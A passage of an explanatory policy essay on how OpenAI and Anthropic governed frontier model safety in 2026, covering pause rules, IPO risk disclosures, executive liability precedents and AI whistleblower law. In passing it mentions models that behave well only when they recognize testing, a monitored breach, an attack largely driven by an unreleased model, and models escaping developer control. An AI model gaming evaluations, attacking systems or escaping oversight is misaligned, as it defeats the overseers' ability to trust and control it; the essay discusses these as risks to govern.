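OpenAI turned some of its emergency measures into standing practice between September and November. On 14 September, Altman wrote that the company now prepared safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model significantly more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He added that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", but that pacing development did not mean stopping it.

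The guidelines came out on 29 September. They recommend fixed thresholds that block further work if a model shows signs of recognizing that it is being tested, since such a model might behave well only during tests. They also recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, and alerts that automatically pause a run and notify somebody on call. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use or release of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

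On 27 June, the evaluation continued unless somebody chose to stop it. With an automatic pause, staff have to decide to restart the run instead, and whoever does so has a reason to explain why.

Under the guidelines, staff should also record dissenting views before a run begins, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all approve the run. A written dissent would be useful evidence if something went wrong later. But two of the three approvers are responsible for research, and none is a junior employee. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

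The November policy requires a safety review before a model moves to wider use. OpenAI expects its safety cases to slow releases, IT之家 reports. The policy also keeps frontier training systems off the live internet, and monitoring now covers all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations. These measures are more specific than OpenAI's earlier promises, and an auditor with access to the company could check most of them.

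By 1 December, Altman and Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit, but Altman and Brockman did not explain who would enforce this requirement. OpenAI's preferred measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text, would be hard to compare between developers, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

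### The stock-market listings

Both companies filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, within about a week of each other. A listing gives founders and employees a chance to sell shares at a high price, and a long delay to a major model could lower that price. Some staff said publicly that they didn't care about the money. Hindustan Times quotes Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, as saying he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a slightly better chance that humanity survives. A company can't assume that all its evaluators would accept that loss.

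OpenAI and Anthropic then made different decisions about going public. Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its listing while safety risks were mounting, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If he meant it, that was a large sacrifice. Sceptics quoted by Hindustan Times suspect both companies had financial reasons to wait, since computing power was getting more expensive and they were competing for business customers. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and had gone public by late November.

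#### What Anthropic told investors

Of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, 93 are about risks. Anthropic acknowledges that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

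Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so Anthropic's financial commitments are better evidence of how it would act. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one arrangement with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was about $5.6 billion.

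Anthropic must pay these bills whether or not a new model is ready. The prospectus also warns that the company may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Longer testing could avoid that expense, so the company has a financial reason to test carefully. But it would pay for the extra testing now and benefit only if the tests found a problem.

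Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a six-week delay would not have put it in financial danger. The pressure probably comes more from rivals and investors' expectations than from a lack of money. Even so, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that, apart from giving outside evaluators access to the company, Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

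The founders collectively hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors will have limited power to push for a faster release. But Mowshowitz also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Whether a safety rule survives commercial pressure therefore depends heavily on the founders' judgement.

### What staff told Axios in November

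*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the dangers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

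OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that last point, because it came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released. A company could withhold every dangerous model from the public and still have a serious accident.

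Anthropic's second point is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus a month earlier. Both could be accurate if the company is willing to delay a particular model but not to slow its overall pace unilaterally. Investors and staff may still have formed different ideas of what Anthropic would do.

Mills's sources described what they feared executives would do, and the article does not report an order to skip a safety procedure. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Still, these people had seen the pauses and the new rules from the inside, and many remained unconvinced. Neither company's reply addressed their specific fear about who makes the final decision.

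### Would the companies have stopped without the publicity?

Executives sometimes acted without a public incident to prompt them. OpenAI's own monitors caught the September breach, its own researchers found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic says its six-week delay had nothing to do with an incident. But every decision with a known date came after July, when journalists, politicians and the companies' own staff were paying close attention. In May and June, before outsiders were watching, OpenAI had similar warnings and kept the evaluations running.

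Better procedures and greater caution among staff probably both contributed to the change between June and September. By September, OpenAI had better monitors and a rule about when to pause, and an engineer who ignored an alarm would have known what happened the last time. The difference matters for the future because such caution usually fades along with public alarm, while a rule can remain in place.

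There is less evidence that junior staff gained any power. In September, employees at several AI companies urged top executives to pause development, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. The executives were also weighing the planned listings, competition from China and the risk that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law. If the employees could have stopped the work themselves, they would not have needed to persuade anybody. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra influenced the outcome, but managers agreed with them, so their case doesn't show what happens when managers disagree.

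The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal record of alarms since August, showing who paused each run, who restarted it, how long that took and whether a manager objected. Many small pauses by on-call engineers, including some that proved unnecessary, would be better evidence that the procedures bind than an 11-day pause ordered by senior management.

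## Do senior managers answer for orders to deviate?

Senior managers seldom answer for orders to deviate from a safety procedure. After an accident, the company may pay a fine and a junior employee may face charges, but the manager who set the deadline usually avoids court. British financial regulators and American prosecutors have punished a few senior people. None of the new AI laws seems to make an executive personally liable for pressing staff to skip a test.

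If the evaluator with the ten-day procedure stops on day four and signs the form, and the model later contributes to somebody's death, investigators will find her signature. They may find nothing from her manager, who only remarked on a call that everyone was counting on Thursday's launch. He can say he relied on her to speak up if four days were too few. Knowledge of the danger may also be scattered among a dozen people at the company, none of whom knew enough to be guilty individually.

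After the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, prosecutors tried the driver, a traffic controller and the manager of train operations for criminal negligence. A jury acquitted all three in 2018. Nobody more senior stood trial for the deaths, although investigators had found fault with the railway's whole safety management system.

### The manslaughter trial after the Herald disaster

British prosecutors tried to hold senior managers criminally responsible after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized. They brought manslaughter charges against the ferry company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people, from the assistant boatswain to former senior officials. The trial collapsed in October 1990 after 27 days, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, ruled that there was too little evidence against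 the company and five of the seven people. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant boatswain.

The prosecution had to prove an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," Turner said. The captain's lawyer pointed out that the same procedures had worked on 60,000 Channel crossings. Normalization of deviance helped the defence, because every safe crossing under a bad system made the danger look less obvious. The official inquiry had found that the directors "did not appreciate their responsibility" for the safety of their ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*. This finding severely criticises the board, but it also suggests why nobody could prove what the directors knew.

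The law made it even harder to convict the company. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that, under the old rule, a company was guilty of manslaughter only if its "controlling mind", a senior individual who could be said to embody the company, was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not combine the failures of several managers to prove the company's guilt.

The Court of Appeal confirmed both points in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), which arose from a 1997 crash at Southall. An express train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Two devices on the express train could have prevented the crash, but both were switched off. The operator pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined £1.5 million for what the trial judge called "a serious fault of senior management". Prosecutors charged only one employee, the driver.

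### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

Parliament replaced the old rule with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. A company is now guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior managers' conduct must be a substantial part of the failure, but prosecutors can combine the failings of several people, and no single manager has to be guilty of a crime.

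This law would have suited the *Herald* case much better. A jury can consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged or led people to tolerate a breach of safety law, which would surely cover managers who joked about a captain's request for warning lights. The Crown Prosecution Service says that near misses, cost cutting and a company's failure to follow its own written procedures may also be relevant. A commercial instruction could therefore become evidence against the company that gave it. The law also covers foreign companies if the fatal harm occurs in the United Kingdom, so in principle it could apply to a Californian AI developer. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and that its bad management helped cause the death, which would be difficult if a criminal had misused the model.

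Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, counted 29 convictions under the Act up to April 2021. Of the convicted companies, 86 percent had a turnover of £10 million or less, and only one was large. Five of the 13 failed prosecutions were against large or very large organizations, which can afford better lawyers and have more layers of management between the boardroom and the accident. Roper argues that calling the law a failure is unfair. About 69 percent of prosecutions led to a conviction, compared with 27 percent under the old rule, and average fines were roughly ten times higher. She attributes the small number of cases mainly to the complicated system for investigating and prosecuting them, rather than to the Act's wording about senior management.

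An individual cannot be guilty of corporate manslaughter, even for helping to commit it. Courts can only fine the organization and order it to fix the problem and publicize the conviction. Prosecutors can charge a director separately with manslaughter by gross negligence, or with a safety offence that the director agreed to or allowed through neglect. But among the first 25 cases that ended in a conviction, directors were convicted of manslaughter in only two and of a safety offence in ten, according to Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases*. In 13 of the 25, prosecutors charged individuals with manslaughter but did not pursue the charges.

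Bargaining probably explains part of why directors escape conviction when their companies are convicted. *Obscuring Corporate Violence* reports the criminologist Steve Tombs's view that directors have in effect secured immunity through the company's guilty plea. Under the old law, a company's guilt depended on a director's, and all but one of the completed convictions of companies also involved a guilty director. The reform made it easier to convict a company, even without convicting anyone who ran it.

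The managers who do go to prison tend to run small firms. *Deadly oversight* (Holder, 2024) gives the example of a food waste company's owner who was sentenced to 13 years after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The owner ran the site day to day, so prosecutors did not have to trace an instruction through several levels of management.

A newer law also extends the company's liability rather than the manager's. Since 29 June 2026, a British company can be liable for any type of offence by one of its senior managers, and good compliance procedures are no defence, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). This gives companies a reason to monitor their senior managers. But the law applies only once a senior manager has committed a crime, and setting an unreasonable deadline usually isn't one.

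### Naming the person in advance

Aviation regulators try to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the American rule, the accountable executive can't easily blame a shortage of money or staff on somebody else. But the rule sets no specific penalty for that person. The rule's effect on behaviour is unknown, since no study has separated it from the effect of the rest of the safety management system.

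Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators can fine or ban a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area. The regulator must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had originally voted to make managers prove that they had, but dropped that requirement before it took effect. A regulator must approve each senior manager before he or she starts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The Financial Conduct Authority also forbids firms to pay their employees' fines.

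The case most like an AI launch involved TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new system in April 2018. The system failed, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. A review commissioned by TSB found that the bank had chosen the completion date first and fitted the plan to it. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for accepting a supplier's assurances of readiness without checking them properly. They did not have to prove that he wanted the system to fail or had ordered anybody to skip a test.

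Abarca's fine was modest, and regulators punished no other individual over the episode. He was responsible for the technology, but the bank's board had approved the timetable. A similar rule at an AI developer could lead to a fine for the head of testing and no penalty for the chief executive who announced the launch date.

In 2018, regulators also fined a chief executive, Jes Staley of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. But such fines are rare. In a survey for a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95 percent of firms said that the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. The number of fines is no better a measure, because a regime that deterred all misconduct would also produce few fines.

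### Don Blankenship and the Upper Big Branch mine

Don Blankenship, chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, is the clearest example of a senior manager who went to prison for putting production ahead of safety rules. An explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. In December 2015, a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully break federal mine safety standards. He received the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

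Prosecutors had much more evidence against Blankenship than most executives leave. In a 2005 memorandum, he told his managers that if anybody asked them to do construction jobs or anything else except mine coal, they should "ignore them and run coal". A week later he sent a second memorandum saying that safety came first. He received production figures from the mine every half hour. He had also recorded many of his own telephone calls, which prosecutors played to the jury. Chris Blanchard, who had run the Massey subsidiary that operated the mine, testified for the prosecution under an immunity agreement.

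Prosecutors did not charge Blankenship with causing the deaths. The jury convicted him of conspiring to break safety standards, which was only a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. It acquitted him of the more serious charges of misleading investors and regulators, which could have brought decades in prison. The mine's security chief got three years for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed.

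The case shows that a court can connect a chief executive with deviations from safety rules underground. Other executives might respond by following the rules, or merely by no longer recording their calls. It is hard to say how much the case deterred them, because mining deaths fell in the following years but coal production and employment also shrank.

### How the Boeing case ended

Nobody at Boeing went to prison over the 737 MAX. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA about the MCAS software, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

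Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million that year to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

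In 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025 the department made a new deal that let Boeing avoid a conviction if it paid or invested about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that he did not agree that dismissal served the public interest, but had no power to refuse it.

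Differences in evidence partly explain the contrast with Blankenship. Many people were involved in the decisions on MCAS over several years, each decision had an engineering justification, and investigators found no memorandum as blunt as his. An AI company's decision to shorten its tests would probably look more like Boeing's.

### What the AI laws punish

The AI laws and agreements impose their penalties or duties almost entirely on organizations:

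| Rule | What it imposes | Is a manager at the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models | No |
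| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent audits of developers | Apparently not |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for outside assessors and auditors | No, though an auditor may be |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | No |

California's $1 million penalty for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework is tiny compared with Anthropic's sales, which brought in that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company might still fear the publicity, or a lawsuit that used the violation as evidence. The European fines are a more serious threat. At the same rate of sales, 3 percent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, enough to make a board ask who had approved the deviation. The law lets the company decide whether that person faces any consequences.

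The audit laws could help indirectly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for SB 315 and two Californian measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. Lehane explains that SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and that AB 1405 covers the registration, independence and accountability of AI auditors. Audits would help later investigators if auditors had to record who approved each exception to a procedure, since that name is usually missing, but not if auditors only compared the published framework with a set of test results.

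President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. However, the executives signed in person, so they would have some trouble claiming later that they didn't know what their companies had promised.

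Victims of an accident could also sue under ordinary negligence law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts ask whether a precaution was reasonable, not only whether it was customary. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a four-day test by showing that its competitors also took four days. However, the company would normally pay the damages, rather than its senior managers.

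An American AI executive may run a greater personal risk by misleading investors than by rushing a test. Muilenburg's settlement concerned what he told investors, and so did the most serious charges against Blankenship. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, its executives could face similar claims if they said the company had safeguards they knew were missing. This gives them a reason to be honest about safety in public, but it doesn't stop them from setting an impossible deadline, particularly if the prospectus has already warned that safeguards might fall short.

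### The boards' safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the four-member committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements with the company, which also promised to put safety decisions before financial ones. Kolter may attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer but is not a director there, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.

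Kolter described the committee's power more mildly than the agreements do, as an ability to "request delays" until the company takes certain precautions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever held back or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The public accounts of OpenAI's 2026 pauses don't show whether it has, since they describe decisions by the company and its executives. Although there are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous model secret, a yearly count of the releases the committee had delayed would reveal very little about any of them. The committee's other three members also sat on OpenAI's board when Kolter spoke, so it was less of an outside check than its separate name suggests.

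Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in reviewing some risk reports, but its main power is to elect directors. It chose Jay Kreps, a technology executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. There is no public record of the Trust blocking a release. Directors it chose could dismiss a chief executive who kept overriding safety staff, but they would probably need months of evidence first, which is too slow to help an evaluator who needs someone to act before a launch that week. The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they vote together.

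Directors face some legal risk if they ignore safety altogether. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. A judge let the case proceed in 2021 because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The case gives other boards a strong reason to set up a safety committee but a weaker reason to let that committee delay anything, since a committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes may be enough to defeat such a lawsuit.

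### Would personal liability encourage concealment?

Managers who can be punished for what they knew have a reason to know less. They may prefer telephone calls to emails, discourage written warnings, or ask for so many signatures that nobody can tell who decided. Staff may also hide mistakes to protect themselves or a manager they like. Airlines' confidential reporting programme works partly because pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an honest mistake, and harsher punishment could discourage the reports that prevent accidents.

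Holding senior managers accountable also creates paperwork. Senior managers in British finance keep records to prove that they took reasonable steps, whether or not the records make anyone safer. In 2025 the government proposed to halve the accountability regime's administrative burden. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster that found officials overlooked uncomfortable facts while complying with formal procedures.

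The same paper argues that good documentation can reduce a careful company's liability, because the company can show a court or an insurer what it did and why. This probably applies to individuals too. A manager who wrote down her reasons for accepting a shorter test has a defence if the reasons were good. Without that record, she would find it harder to defend herself if the evaluator remembered the call.

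A law can avoid most of the danger of concealment by not punishing people for errors and bad outcomes. It could protect an evaluator who misreads a result, and a manager who openly accepts a risk within his authority and turns out to be wrong. It would punish a manager who orders a deviation he has no authority to approve, or who hides one. He might still try to conceal the order, so hiding it should carry a heavier penalty than giving it. At Upper Big Branch, the security chief's sentence for obstructing the investigation was three times as long as the sentence the chief executive, Blankenship, received for conspiring to break the safety rules. American law therefore already punished concealment severely, but its penalty for the conspiracy was too light for a chief executive when 29 people had died in his mine.

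## Can an employee safely refuse or report such an order?

An employee of an AI developer has some legal protection if she reports a dangerous order to her company or to a government. She has less if she refuses the order, and very little if she tells a journalist. A penalty for managers who order deviations would have little effect if nobody dared to report the orders.

Only a refusal can prevent the deviation. If the evaluator declines to sign off a four-day test, her company has to wait, change the rule or find somebody else to sign. If she signs and complains afterwards, customers may be using the model before anyone reads her complaint. An internal report also leaves the decision with the company's managers. A regulator or a newspaper may understand the model less well, but has no stake in the launch.

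### The right to refuse dangerous work

American workers have only a narrow right to refuse. In June 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later, a foreman ordered two other men onto the screen. They refused, so he sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects such refusals.

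The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, protects a worker who refuses a task only if all of these conditions are met:

- The worker reasonably feared death or serious injury.
- The refusal was in good faith.
- The worker had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment.
- There was no time for a government inspection, or one had already taken place.
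- Where possible, the worker asked the employer to correct the danger and did not succeed.

OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* describes a right to refuse work in which "you would be exposed to the hazard". The evaluator would not meet this condition, because signing a form does not endanger her.

The regulation gives even factory workers limited help. The court noted that employees cannot use the regulation to make an employer fix a hazard or move other workers away from it. Employers do not have to pay workers for time spent refusing work, according to *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981). A worker also risks dismissal if a judge decides that the fear was unreasonable, and has only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint, according to OSHA's *Workers Have Rights!*.

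Seafarers have a broader right. The US Seaman's Protection Act forbids employers to punish anyone working on an American ship for refusing a duty that the person reasonably expects to cause serious injury to themselves, other seamen "or the public". The seaman must first ask the employer to correct the danger. A captain on an American ship who refused to sail into a gale could rely on this law as well as on her overriding authority. Elsewhere, the Maritime Labour Convention forbids employers to retaliate against seafarers who complain, but each country has to enforce it.

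Federal law also protects truck drivers who refuse to drive when they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or the public, but enforcing the right can take years. In January 2009, the brakes on Alphonse Maddin's trailer froze beside an Illinois highway, and the heater in his cab did not work. His employer told him to stay with the trailer or drag it. After about three hours he unhitched it and drove away to get warm, and the company fired him for abandoning the load. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 2016.

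Airline employees who report safety violations have had federal protection since 2000, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers' staff after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2016 Karlene Petitt, a Delta pilot, gave her managers a long report criticizing the airline's safety management system. Delta sent her to a psychiatrist, who diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. Other doctors rejected the diagnosis, but it kept her from flying for more than a year. In 2020 a Labor Department judge ruled that Delta had retaliated against her.

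European aviation law forbids employers to penalize staff for reporting an incident, except in cases of deliberate or grossly careless conduct. Confidential programmes like NASA's also remove the reporter's name. Removing the name protects reporters well when hundreds of pilots use the same runway. It would protect them less at an AI developer, because if only three people tested a model, their manager could probably guess which of them had complained.

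### How often employers retaliate, and how often they fix the problem

Estimates of retaliation depend heavily on whom researchers study. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the identifiable employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. The survey covered ordinary complaints, while the fraud cases were major scandals in which executives had much more to lose. An evaluator who delays an important launch is probably in a situation closer to the fraud cases.

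Whistleblowers who complain to OSHA about retaliation seldom win outright. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that about a fifth of complaints ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlements. Some of the rest were presumably weak, but an employee deciding whether to speak up will notice how few succeed.

There is less evidence on whether companies correct the problem. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for employers, found that its typical customer substantiated slightly under half of the reports it investigated in 2023, but a substantiated report does not always lead to a fix. Stubben and Welch (2020) found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This suggests that managers act on some reports, though another possible explanation is that better-run companies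 get more of them.

AI developers do not appear to publish comparable figures, so the evidence consists of disputed individual cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, sent board members a memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was inadequate. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI says it fired him for leaking information, not for raising concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a later case, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

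Neither case proves retaliation. But colleagues who know only that somebody objected and then lost her job may decide to keep quiet, whatever the real reason was.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. Her employer may not retaliate against her for reporting if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

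SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to create a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold, and that the law does not count an attack directed by a human, however large. An evaluator who has lost six days of testing can't easily show that any of this is likely, because the missing tests were meant to provide that evidence.

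Reporting that the company broke its own rules is much easier. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if the framework promises ten days of testing and the company allows four, an employee can report a violation without estimating the number of deaths. California's general whistleblower law protects every employee who makes such a report, not only safety staff. Californian courts have also protected employees who report a violation to the manager responsible for it. An email telling a manager that his deadline breaks the framework could therefore count as a protected report.

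The same general law forbids employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in something that would violate a statute. This gives the evaluator a right to refuse that federal workplace law does not, even though the danger is to strangers. But courts have required employees to show that taking part would have broken the law, so she could lose her case over an honest mistake. If the ten-day rule appears only in an internal manual, or her superiors have already changed it to four days, the order may not break any law.

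SB 53 has strong provisions for the evaluator if she sues. She has to show only that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. That order stays in force during an appeal, which would have helped Maddin.

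Contractors have much less protection than employees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that neither SB 53 nor the general law covers them, although AI companies often use contractors to test models. Early drafts of SB 53 did, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

#### The anonymous channel

Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

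This should make it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint, but a quarterly summary could reach the board two months after a launch. The law also doesn't specify who runs the channel or investigates complaints. The Institute for Law & AI warns that it could be the legal department, which works for the company, or an executive whom an employee might want to report. The exclusion doesn't cover managers below the rank of officer, so the head of testing could end up investigating a complaint about his own deadline. Companies may be able to work out who complained, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

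### Europe and Congress

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff, and gives some protection to relatives who might face retaliation at work. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report directly to a regulator. The directive also protects people who go public in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or a regulator has failed to act in time.

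The European Commission opened a channel for confidential tips about AI in November 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that American insiders might use it if they have no expert office to approach in the United States. The Commission would probably consider their reports, but an employee in San Francisco would have trouble using European law to protect their job.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so, like American law, it is weak at protecting employees who report a dangerous act that is legal. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include that the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from its models.

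| What the employee does | In California | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sign | Protected if signing would break a law | No specific protection under the whistleblower directive |
| Reports inside the company | Protected for suspected violations; safety staff also for catastrophic risks | Protected for suspected breaches of the AI Act |
| Reports to a government | Same as above | Same as above |
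| Tells the press | Not explicitly protected | Protected in limited cases |

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

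The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger, even one that is not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard much broader than SB 53's "catastrophic" threshold, and arguably better suited to risks as uncertain as those of advanced AI. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes out of court. But it is written for people who report information, so an evaluator who refused to sign would be wise to report her reasons as well.

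*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill, and its sponsors come from both parties. A separate House draft combines whistleblower protection with a three-year ban on state laws governing model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the draft's wording, Californian employees could gain federal protection but lose some of what SB 53 gives them.

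### Non-disparagement agreements and reporting policies

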